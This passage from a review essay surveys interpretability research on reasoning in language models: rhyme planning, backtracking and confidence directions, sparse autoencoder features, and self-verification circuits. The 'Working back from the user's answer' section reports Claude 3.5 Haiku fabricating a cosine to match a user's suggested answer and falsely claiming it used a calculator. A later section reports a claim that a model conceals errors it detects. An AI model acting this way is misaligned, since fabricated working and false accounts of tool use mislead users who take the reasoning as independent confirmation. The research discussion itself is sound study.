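The rows are only roughly comparable, because the Claude experiments targeted particular words and the others targeted any word with the right sound. Ma and Rui's figures come from five pairs of prompts. Still, the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other two open models is too large for these differences to explain. Model size doesn't explain it either, since the Llama model is the largest of the three.

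*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which changing the planned rhyme also changes an earlier word in the line. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight". When the researchers swapped the directions for "fight" and "light", "the coming fight" became "morning light".

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3 couplets. The larger models showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending led them to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When the researchers steered the models towards a different sound, they produced the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. With that steering still applied, the models reached the new rhyme about equally often whether they were finishing the original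 line or the altered one, so the altered wording had not made the rhyme easier to reach. The clearest plans covered short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night".

This conflicts with Maar and colleagues' conclusion that planning is universal, even though their models included Qwen3. The two tests set different standards. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line leads to its rhyme more often than chance, and a short phrase before the last word could be enough for that. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a new goal makes the model write a line that suits that goal better.

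Most of this evidence comes from poetry, where researchers know what the goal is and where to look for it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) located the planning site for rhymes in small open models but could not find one for code or cooking text, because the available features did not separate the possible goals clearly enough. The models may also plan when writing code or cooking text, but this method cannot detect it.

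### Working back from the user's answer

In the last case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It cannot compute such a cosine directly. The user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model gave 0.8 for the cosine, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755.

In the graph, the 0.8 comes from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model divides 4 by 5 and presents the result as the cosine. When Lindsey and colleagues weakened the features for "4", "5" or division by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the answer the user suggested, the model changed its working to reach the new answer.

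For comparison, the researchers gave the model a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64. It computed the square root of 64 as 8 regardless of the answer the user suggested. When it had to find the cosine without a suggested answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph for that response shows no sign of a calculation, although the method could have missed one.

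*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post on this research, describes both the rhyme and the cosine as cases where Claude settles on an ending and then works out how to get there. But the cosine case is much closer to backward chaining than the rhyme is, because the model derived an exact condition from its goal. If the result is to be 4 and the last step multiplies by 5, the cosine has to be 0.8.

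The model left out the rest of the procedure. A backward chainer accepts its goal only if the conditions lead back to known facts; otherwise it could prove anything. The model asserted the condition it needed, that the cosine was 0.8, without evidence.

In the trace, the model gives the cosine, multiplies it by 5 and gets 4, so anyone labelling the text would call it forward chaining. The trace doesn't show that the model started from the user's answer and worked backward. Brinkmann and colleagues' network also wrote its path forward after finding each node backward, but this did no harm because its paths were nearly always right. Here, a user who had got 4 would be misled into taking the model's working as independent confirmation.

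This one example shows that a model's written reasoning can run in a different direction from its internal computation, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues call the prompt somewhat artificial, and they had a clear idea of what they might find. Their graph also doesn't explain why the model used the user's answer, since that depends on attention patterns that the method holds fixed.

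Hanna and Ameisen could not look for the same mechanism in Qwen-3, because models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with such tasks. Maar and colleagues point to behavioural studies in which models, including newer reasoning models, often write explanations that justify a wrong answer suggested to them. Those studies indicate that a suggested answer can shape a model's working, but they don't show whether the model calculates backwards from that answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it divided 4 by 5.

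## An internal direction that makes models backtrack

An attribution graph shows how a model produced one token, but a long trace may backtrack many times and for different reasons. To study backtracking across many traces, researchers have mostly used steering vectors. In a 2025 experiment, Venhoff and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking, and had distilled R1 models answer them. GPT-4o then divided the traces into passages and labeled each as one of six types: restating the task, deduction, recalling knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, or backtracking.

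By this measure, distilled models backtrack more than ordinary ones. On 100 of the tasks, five distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, and five ordinary models of similar sizes averaged 14.4. The distilled models also used a larger share of their sentences for backtracking and uncertainty.

To decide where to steer, Venhoff and colleagues computed a vector at every layer and estimated how much adding it would change the model's next-token prediction. The estimated effect was largest in the middle layers. They ignored the earliest layers, where some vectors closely resembled the representations of particular tokens. The resulting vector could raise or lower the share of backtracking text in all three models they steered.

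GPT-4o's instructions described backtracking loosely, as the model deciding to change its approach. In one example, R1 was solving a riddle about what has cities without houses, forests without trees and rivers without water (a map). It considered a city with no residential buildings, found that this didn't quite fit, and wrote "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that *displays* cities". GPT-4o labelled this sentence as backtracking. R1 dropped one idea for another, but the passage doesn't show it returning to an earlier choice and taking an option it had passed over. The vector may therefore represent only a change of approach.

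The backtracking vector also overlaps with the vector for uncertainty. Venhoff and colleagues argue from their steering results that the two behaviours have different mechanisms, but they measured only how each vector affects its corresponding behaviour. They would also have to show that the backtracking vector leaves expressions of uncertainty unchanged.

### A signal the base model already has

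In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared a distilled model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it was made from. They computed their vector from text before the backtracking, when the model has not yet written "wait" or anything like it. A window 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking, usually at the start of the preceding sentence, gave the best results. They also computed a second vector from the base model's activations as it read the distilled model's traces.

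Both vectors made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither had this effect on the base model. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Some similarity is unsurprising, because the distilled model began as a copy of the base model and both read the same text. The difference between the two models' responses is more informative. When the base model reads a passage that leads up to backtracking, it computes something that triggers these words in the distilled model but not in the base model itself. Ward and colleagues conclude that training connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

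Almost any disturbance might make a model backtrack, so Ward, Lin and colleagues compared the backtracking vector with several other interventions. They added random noise, added the model's average activation, amplified existing activations, and steered with vectors for deduction and for restating the task. The backtracking vector produced far more instances of "wait" than any of these. Noise also had some effect, and the output stayed coherent. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, they describe this effect as small, but it suggests that backtracking can partly be a response to anything unusual in the model's internal state.

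The base model's layer 10 vector must work through computations in later layers, rather than by directly making the word "wait" more probable. To choose a token, a transformer compares its final activation with a direction for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison with a vector from an earlier layer. The layer 10 vector had no significant overlap with the directions for "wait" and "but". Vectors from later layers did overlap with them, but they were less effective for steering.

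The direction performed badly as a probe. It was active throughout much of the trace, and Ward and colleagues found that the direction's activity and backtracking could each occur without the other. Steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. They suggest that the direction is one of several signals the model combines. They also looked into whether it represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

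Counting words is also an imperfect way to measure backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63 per cent of sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, and 48 per cent under strong steering. When the researchers judged sentences themselves, their figure was higher, at about 83 per cent, partly because GPT-4o had labelled some of these sentences as uncertainty. Word counts may also underestimate the effect of steering on the base model, which could change its approach without writing "wait" or "hmm".

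The word "wait" also introduces several kinds of step. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) studied the same pair of models and found a small set of features that make "wait" more or less likely. Different features led to different continuations, including starting over, recalling knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability of the answer through a trace and found that "wait" often occurs near a sudden jump in that probability. The word tends to extend or reconsider the current line of work before the jump, and more often introduces a check or a restatement after it. A vector that makes a model write "wait" more often could be encouraging any of these steps.

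### Abilities and when to use them

If a base model already has a signal that can trigger backtracking, it may also have the abilities that a reasoning model uses. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026) by building hybrids of the two kinds of model.

They first found categories of reasoning without choosing them in advance. They averaged a reasoning model's activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The versions they used had only 5 to 15 features, so the autoencoder sorted the sentences into a few broad types, which a language model then named. For each type, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the token the reasoning model would write.

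In the hybrid, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model reads along. Where the two predict the same next token, the base model writes it without help. Where they disagree, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activations to pick a category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. A small additional network sets the strength. The measure of success is the share of the gap in accuracy that the hybrid closes:

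$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

On one set of mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1 per cent. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning, scored 95.8 per cent, and the hybrid scored 81.8. The hybrid therefore closed 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap, or 60 per cent. A distilled model with the same base scored 97.5 per cent, but its hybrid scored only 66.4, closing 15 per cent of the gap.

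The table gives average recovery over three sets of mathematics problems. A negative figure means that the hybrid did worse than the base model.

| Reasoning model | Training | Recovery | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95% | 5–7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81% | 5–9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 62% | 6–7% |
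| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 68% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −2% | 12–16% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3% | 13–18% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 19% | 13–15% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 20% | 23–24% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 20% | 22–29% |

Venhoff and colleagues report averages of 76 per cent for reinforcement learning and 11 per cent for distillation. The 11 per cent average seems to include QwQ-32B, since the four purely distilled models average about 8 per cent. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. This is plausible because only distillation trains a model on another model's text.

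The averages include some weak comparisons. The smallest reinforcement-learned model had gained only about 9 points on the problems above, so its hybrid had little to recover. At 1.5 billion parameters, the distilled model scored 93.4 per cent on those problems and the reinforcement-learned one 58.6, so the two hybrids had very different targets. The fairest comparison is between the models with 32 billion parameters, which share a base model and have similar scores. The difference in recovery is still large between those two.

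Both the choice of ability and the timing mattered. In two of the reinforcement-learned pairs, the full hybrid recovered about 77 per cent of the gap on two of the problem sets. Choosing the ability at random reduced this to 20 to 28 per cent. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random moments recovered −8 per cent of the gap for the smaller pair and 28 per cent for the larger.

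The reasoning model still contributes a good deal to the hybrid, because it determines when to steer and in which category. It can hardly be supplying the answers through so few vectors and so few steered tokens, but the timing alone is useful because it shows where a stronger model would write something different. This may be why randomly chosen categories still recovered some of the gap.

The evidence on backtracking is indirect, because recovery measures accuracy with all the categories in use and Venhoff and colleagues did not test backtracking alone. The pair that Ward and colleagues studied, Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, is one of the pairs that recovered nothing. The two findings are compatible if the base model can detect the conditions under which the distilled model backtracks but cannot then backtrack itself. Alternatively, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, their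 method of training vectors may work badly for distilled models.

### Is the signal a lack of confidence?

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models backtrack when they have little confidence in their work. They looked at answer proposals, which are sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. They used three 32-billion-parameter models and five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

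The models rarely changed their answers. In 84 to 89 per cent of runs, a model proposed only one distinct answer, but proposed it about five to nine times on average before stopping.

| Model | Runs with one distinct answer | Average proposals in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 |

When a proposal didn't end the trace, the next word was "wait", "but", "hmm" or something similar in 52 to 62 per cent of cases. Cheng and colleagues call this backtracking. By the definitions used here, a model that questions its answer and then reaches it again has usually verified it. It may also have backtracked, for instance by trying another method, but the counts don't cover what happens between proposals.

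To measure confidence, the researchers interrupted the trace after each proposal with the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They computed a confidence direction as the difference of means between high-confidence and low-confidence proposals. For comparison, they computed a commitment direction from the difference between final proposals, after which the model stopped, and earlier ones, after which it continued.

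The table shows how much each direction could change the model's behavior. Each figure is the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting the direction.

| Model | Direction | Probability of a backtracking word | Stated confidence (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 0.59 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | 0.64 | 1.2 |
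| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | 0.74 | 6.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Commitment | 0.81 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking words about as well as the commitment direction did, although nobody had selected its examples for backtracking. The commitment direction, however, hardly changed stated confidence. This is what one would expect if confidence influences the decision to continue and the commitment direction acts closer to the choice of words. The logit lens results also fit this explanation. In Olmo, the confidence direction runs from words such as "flawless" to words such as "questionable", while the commitment direction runs from "However" and "But" to the marker that closes the trace. The two directions are nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.03.

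Confidence is probably only part of the signal. Cheng and colleagues built another direction from proposals where a backtracking word was likely and proposals where it was not. This direction changed the probability of a backtracking word by 0.79 to 0.95, more than the confidence direction did, but had little effect on stated confidence.

They also considered whether the confidence direction might really encode position, since models tend to state higher confidence later in a trace. They built a new version of the direction from high-confidence and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. Matching the proposals this way removed 83 per cent of the difference in position, and the new direction kept 89 per cent of the effect on backtracking words.

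Steering also changed what the models wrote over longer stretches. When Cheng and colleagues let models continue from a proposal in the middle of a trace, raising confidence shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average and removed about four later proposals. Lowering confidence added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy changed by 1.2 percentage points at most. On one competition problem, Olmo had proposed 107 and then written that the answer might be smaller. When steered toward higher confidence, it wrote "So I'll go with 107", which was correct.

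Raising confidence from the start was riskier. It shortened traces by 8 to 20 per cent but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo's score on one mathematics competition fell from 80.8 to 75.8 per cent, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the drop could be due to chance. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering avoided most of the loss in accuracy but shortened traces by less.

The direction strongly affects whether a model keeps working but only weakly affects whether it finds a different answer. Cheng and colleagues examined wrong answers that models had proposed to problems the same model had solved at some point. Without steering, the models went on to the right answer in 16 or 17 per cent of continuations, and with lowered confidence in 18 or 19 per cent. Even with lowered confidence, at least 70 per cent of continuations ended with the answer the model had already proposed.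 If the direction controlled a search for alternatives, lowering confidence should have helped more.

Stated confidence is also a weak predictor of when a model will stop. Its rank correlation with stopping was 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within single runs. The highest possible values were just under 0.6, because most proposals are not final. In runs with a wrong final answer, the correlation across proposals was close to zero.

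The internal direction tracked stopping better in two of the models. On the test proposals, activity along the direction had a correlation with stopping of 0.49 for Olmo and 0.64 for Qwen, both trained with reinforcement learning. The correlation was zero for the distilled model, even though steering worked at least as well there. Activity along the direction did predict backtracking words in the distilled model, so what's missing is a connection between those words and stopping. Distillation may have taught the model when to write "wait" without connecting this to when to finish.

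Models also stop for other reasons. In some traces, the model remarks on how much time it has spent and settles for an answer without expressing confidence in it. The wording of the trace also affects when models stop. When Cheng and colleagues inserted a confident statement of the answer after the model had proposed it, the share of runs that ended within 128 tokens rose by 16 to 44 percentage points. Even the neutral sentence "So the answer is X" raised it by 6 to 24 points, so some of the effect may come from repeating the answer rather than from expressing confidence.

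It is still unclear whether this direction is related to the one Ward and colleagues found. They studied a smaller model and looked at backtracking anywhere in a trace, while Cheng and colleagues looked only at the moments after an answer.

### Features that respond to cue words

Steering vectors come from a contrast that the researcher chose, so their names may be doubtful. Sparse autoencoders find features without such a contrast, but researchers who want a feature for reasoning usually search for one that is more active on reasoning text than on other text, and the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to words like "wait" and "let".

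They give a mathematical reason to expect the latter. Suppose that an activation in reasoning text has two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\mathbf{v}_1 + b\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ is random variation spread over $k-1$ other directions, which stands for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. A sparse autoencoder pays a penalty $\lambda$ for activity in its features, and in this simple case it discards any component smaller than $\lambda/2$. The more directions the variation covers, the smaller each component is. The share of the variation that survives is at most

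$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

If $\lambda$ is half of $b$, up to 48 per cent can survive when the variation covers 16 directions, but no more than 0.3 per cent when it covers 144. The cue lies in a single direction, so it survives much more easily. Ma and colleagues present this as motivation for their experiments, not as a model of how autoencoders train.

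The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Each tested the 100 features that best separated worked reasoning from ordinary web text. Inserting a few of each feature's most strongly activating tokens into passages of web text was enough to raise the activity of 45 to 90 per cent of the features, counting small effects. In the 14 main combinations, the effect was large for 23 to 66 of the 100 features.

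Ma and colleagues then examined 248 features that had not responded to inserted tokens. They used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each feature detected, write text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrase reasoning that had activated the feature. A feature failed if it responded to the text without reasoning and barely responded to the paraphrases. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find such cases, and none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

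In a small steering test, strengthening three of the features lowered accuracy in five of six cases and left it unchanged in the sixth. Ma and colleagues give this result little weight, because adding a few words to a trace can also change a model's scores.

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing any of the three features most active during reasoning severely impaired the model's ability to write formal mathematics. The features therefore seem to carry information about format as well as reasoning, so a drop in performance after suppressing them doesn't show which of the two mattered.

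Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model could represent reasoning across many features, none of which would pass their test alone. Their standard is also demanding, and it would help to know how many features with an undisputed meaning survive ten rounds of attempts to refute them. Most of the models in the main experiments were ordinary chat models reading text that someone else had written, and a feature might play a different role when a reasoning model writes its own trace.

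The hybrid models also provide a partial answer. Venhoff and colleagues' autoencoder sorted sentences within reasoning traces, so it couldn't rely on differences between those traces and web text, and its choice of category clearly improved the results. But a category could be useful even if it depended on cue words, since a reasoning model's cue words often indicate what kind of step comes next. The hybrid needs a reliable signal for when to steer, which a feature can provide without representing the reasoning itself.

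Ward and colleagues' control for "wait" shows only that their vector doesn't produce the word directly, whereas Ma and colleagues test what activates a feature. The direction Ward and colleagues found is active in so much ordinary text that it would probably fail that test too.

### Reversals without any text

Cue words can't mislead anyone about a model that writes no trace. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that does its extra computation internally. It passes its activations through the same four layers again and again:

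$$h_i = R(h_{i-1}), \qquad p_i = \text{softmax}(C(h_i))$$

Here $R$ is the repeated block, $h_i$ is the internal state after $i$ repetitions, and $C$ is the output stage, which turns that state into probabilities $p_i$ for the next token. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of repetitions, so its output stage works on the state after any of them. Cui and Ye could therefore see which answer the model would have given if it had stopped after each repetition.

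They wrote 260 questions with four possible answers and ran the model for 30 repetitions on each, with the answers in 25 different orders. One question asks how to classify starfish, after noting that they aren't fish. At first the model gave the four options similar probabilities. Then "fish" became the most probable, before "echinoderm", the right answer, overtook it.

Cui and Ye count a case as backtracking if one answer leads for at least three repetitions in a row and a different answer later leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. This happened in 32 per cent of cases. The final answer was right in 52 per cent of them, and accuracy was 34 per cent higher than in the rest. If this is a relative gain, accuracy without backtracking was about 39 per cent, so the model was often wrong in both groups.

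In 72 per cent of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The other two wrong options account for the remaining 28 per cent, so either the model never abandoned a right answer, which would be remarkable, or the figures leave those cases out. The rate expected by chance is therefore one in three, rather than the one in four that Cui and Ye use, but 72 per cent is far above both.

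The higher accuracy doesn't prove that reversing helps, because cases with and without reversals involve different questions. A question with one tempting wrong answer may be easier for the model than one it has no information about. Measuring the benefit would require comparing the model's answers before and after each reversal, including any cases where it switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

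Studies of other models that reason internally suggest caution about claims of search. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) examined two methods, Coconut and CODI, that replace written steps with internal ones. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer when Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed the internal steps, although earlier work had suggested that Coconut explores many paths at once on such problems. On arithmetic problems, the models did need at least some of the steps. Huginn's later repetitions clearly matter in the cases with reversals, since stopping earlier would have produced a different answer.

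However, the leading answer can change without the model testing and rejecting one option, then going back to try another. A depth-first program tries a second option only after the first has failed, whereas Huginn has all four options in its prompt and gives each a probability throughout. "Fish" may lead early because it is closely associated with the question, and "echinoderm" may overtake it because the relevant knowledge takes more repetitions to have an effect.

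Cui and Ye's measurements don't fully support their explanation that the model makes a quick match on meaning, then verifies and corrects it more slowly. They found that the model's probabilities took 54 per cent longer to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. A search through the options would produce this result, but so would closer competition between them. A better test would be to remove only "fish" and see when "echinoderm" begins to gain on the other two options. "Echinoderm" should start to rise earlier if the model has to reject "fish" first, and at about the same point if the options simply compete.

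## How models check their own answers internally

Cui and Ye could not tell whether Huginn tested "fish" before dropping it. Such a test is easier to find in a Countdown model, because the prompt contains the number that each attempt has to match. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown using the R1-Zero recipe. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs more alike, which is usually a drawback but here gave the researchers traces with a fixed format. The model writes one attempt after another and marks each as "(this works)" or, if the target is 28, "(not 28)". The verdict always immediately follows an opening bracket, so the researchers knew exactly where to look.

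### Comparing a result with the target

In one puzzle, the model has to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40. After four failed attempts, it writes 40 × 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28 and opens a bracket. Its next word will be "this" or "not". At this point, certain attention heads attend to the 28 in the prompt and pass information to later layers. If the result matches the target, neurons in those layers make words such as "success" more likely, and the model writes "this works".

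Lee and colleagues first worked back from the model's output. They trained probes to predict the model's verdict on its answer from its activations, and the probes were usually more than 90 per cent accurate after the first few layers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations when it is active, so they picked out the neurons whose vectors were closest to the probes' directions. Some of these vectors make the model more likely to output words like "yes" and "correctly", and others make it more likely to output words like "failed", often in Chinese.

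Starting from the input, the researchers looked for attention heads that gave at least 10 per cent of their attention to the target when an attempt was correct. They found 33 among the model's 576 heads, mostly in the first half of the network. They then ranked these 33 by how strongly their weights would activate the "success" neurons, and removed them one at a time. The check failed once they had removed three heads, all in the same layer.

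The main test used 300 puzzles that the model had solved and marked as solved. Switching off the "success" neurons made the model less certain, but "this" remained its most likely next word. Without the three heads, the model still wrote the right sum, but it almost always marked it as wrong and went on trying indefinitely. Most of the "success" neurons also stopped activating, which supports the proposed link between the heads and the neurons.

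The three heads are only part of the mechanism. Other ways of ranking heads produced different sets that also disabled the check, one with eight heads and two with 17. One head appears in every set. Lee and colleagues therefore claim to have found critical components, not a complete circuit.

The check is also narrow, as another of their examples shows. The target is 46, the numbers are 3, 87 and 38, and the model's first attempt, 87 − 38 − 3, is correct. The model miscalculates it as 113, writes "(not 46)" and moves on. It compared 113 with 46 correctly but didn't check the arithmetic that produced 113.

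Similar components exist in other models. Lee and colleagues gave the original Qwen2.5-3B five worked examples so that it would use the same format. Removing the 33 heads disabled its check too, but removing the three had less effect, so reinforcement learning may have concentrated an existing mechanism in fewer heads. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, they had to remove 351 of 1,920 heads, and even then the model usually recovered, first marking a correct solution as wrong and then writing "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." It evidently has other ways to check a result. Removing almost a fifth of a model's heads is also imprecise, so this result is weaker evidence of where the check takes place.

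### Checking without a target

Lee and colleagues distinguish checks against something in the prompt from checks that depend on general knowledge, and they studied only the first kind. Checking a proof step requires more, because there is no stated result to match. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs graders to decide whether each step follows from earlier ones, whether the conditions of a theorem hold, and whether the proof leaves out any cases. To check a factual claim, a model has to compare it with something it learned in training.

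Small models can check an answer by matching digits even when they have the information to do a better check. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters whether solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." were valid. The models often answered correctly, and the researchers traced this ability to attention heads that compare the digits of the two results, here 16 and 13.

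If the models relied on this comparison, they should miss an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," and they did. Qwen-2.5-1.5B got only about 12 per cent of such cases right, although all four models could complete the sum correctly every time. The correct result became readable only in the higher layers, too late to be used in the comparison, which took place in the middle ones. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied information from a high layer into a low one, accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

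### Probes for correct answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for signs in a model's activations that an answer is correct when the prompt does not give the answer. They took traces from five distilled R1 models and from QwQ-32B, and cut them into pieces at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash found the intermediate answer in each piece and marked it right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict from the activation at the end of each piece whether its answer was marked right.

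The table shows how well the probes ranked correct answers above wrong ones for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where guessing again scores 0.5.

| Probe trained on | School word problems | Harder mathematics | Competition problems | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Harder mathematics | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

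The probes transferred well between the two easier sets of mathematics problems but poorly from mathematics to logic. On school word problems, the probe trained on harder mathematics scored 0.83, about the same as the probe trained on the school problems (0.82). Probes scored higher on larger models, with a score above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on competition problems.

Accuracy alone makes the probes look better than they are. The probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B was right 80 per cent of the time on the harder mathematics, but about 77 per cent of the answers in its training data were correct, so always guessing "correct" would do nearly as well. The probe for QwQ-32B reached 83 per cent on school problems by classifying almost every answer as correct.

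Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration, the average gap between the probability a probe gives and the share of answers that are correct. The gap was 0.10 or less in 21 of 24 combinations of model and problem set. Calibration transferred less well than ranking did. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the gap grew from 0.03 to 0.28 when they moved the probe from the harder mathematics to competition problems.

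They then used a probe to decide when R1-Distill-Llama-8B should stop. Stopping at the first answer with a probability above 0.85 saved about 24 per cent of the tokens, and accuracy fell only from 88.6 to 88.2 per cent. A stricter threshold of 0.9 saved 19 per cent with no loss of accuracy. For a similar number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5 per cent, compared with 87.4 per cent using the probe.

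Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use this information. The savings from stopping early do show that the model often continues when a probe could have been used to stop it. But the experiment never changed the activations, so it cannot show whether the model uses the information for anything else. *ChainSearch* (2026) points out this gap and proposes closing it with small models trained from scratch.

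### Correct answers or easy problems?

A probe that detected only how hard a problem is would still score well, because answers to hard problems are more often wrong. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) rated each DeepSeek-R1 attempt only by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded, and this gave a score of 0.873. A probe on early parts of R1-Distill-7B's traces seemed to predict correctness across problems, but did no better than chance at separating right from wrong attempts at the same problem. This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' result, because their probes read activations after an answer, when there is more to evaluate. But difficulty may account for part of their scores.

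It probably explains much of the result in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), where a probe scored 0.95 at predicting whether a trace by Qwen2.5-3B ends in a wrong answer. The model's stated confidence hardly differed between wrong and correct traces, averaging 4.55 and 4.87 out of 5 respectively. The researchers take this to mean that the model detects its errors and conceals them.

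But the probe was poor at choosing between attempts. Given 12 attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a random choice and 75 per cent for a majority vote. At least one attempt was correct on 88 per cent of the problems, so a probe that reliably told right attempts from wrong ones on the same problem should have come much closer to 88 per cent. For a distilled R1 model, the probe's scores for right and wrong attempts at the same problem did not differ significantly.

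Yuan and colleagues also tried to correct errors by changing the activations. Steering against the probe's direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and blending in activations from correct traces could reduce accuracy to zero. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The blending experiment only weakly supports this, because activations from one text may not fit the words of another. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) gives a cleaner example of information that a probe can read but the model may not use. A probe could read problem difficulty at every layer of a Qwen model, but pushing the activations along the difficulty direction did not change how long the model reasoned.

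How much activations help predict correctness also depends on the baseline. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes a small network that reads a model's activations and attention patterns and predicts correctness better than large external judges. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026), adding activations to a strong predictor that already used everything available on the output side improved its score by only 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

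### Where stated confidence comes from

Two studies from Google DeepMind come closer to showing that a model uses an internal judgement of its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model works out its confidence when someone requests it or beforehand. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. In their prompt, a line break follows the answer, and the request for a confidence rating comes later. The model cannot use later text when it processes the line break, so nothing it computes there can be a response to the request.

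Steering at the line break changed the model's confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35, while steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. Replacing a high-confidence answer's line-break activation with one from a low-confidence answer to another question lowered the rating, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The model therefore seems to evaluate an answer as it finishes writing it, store the result and retrieve it later. The stored signal also predicted the rating better than the answer's token probabilities alone.

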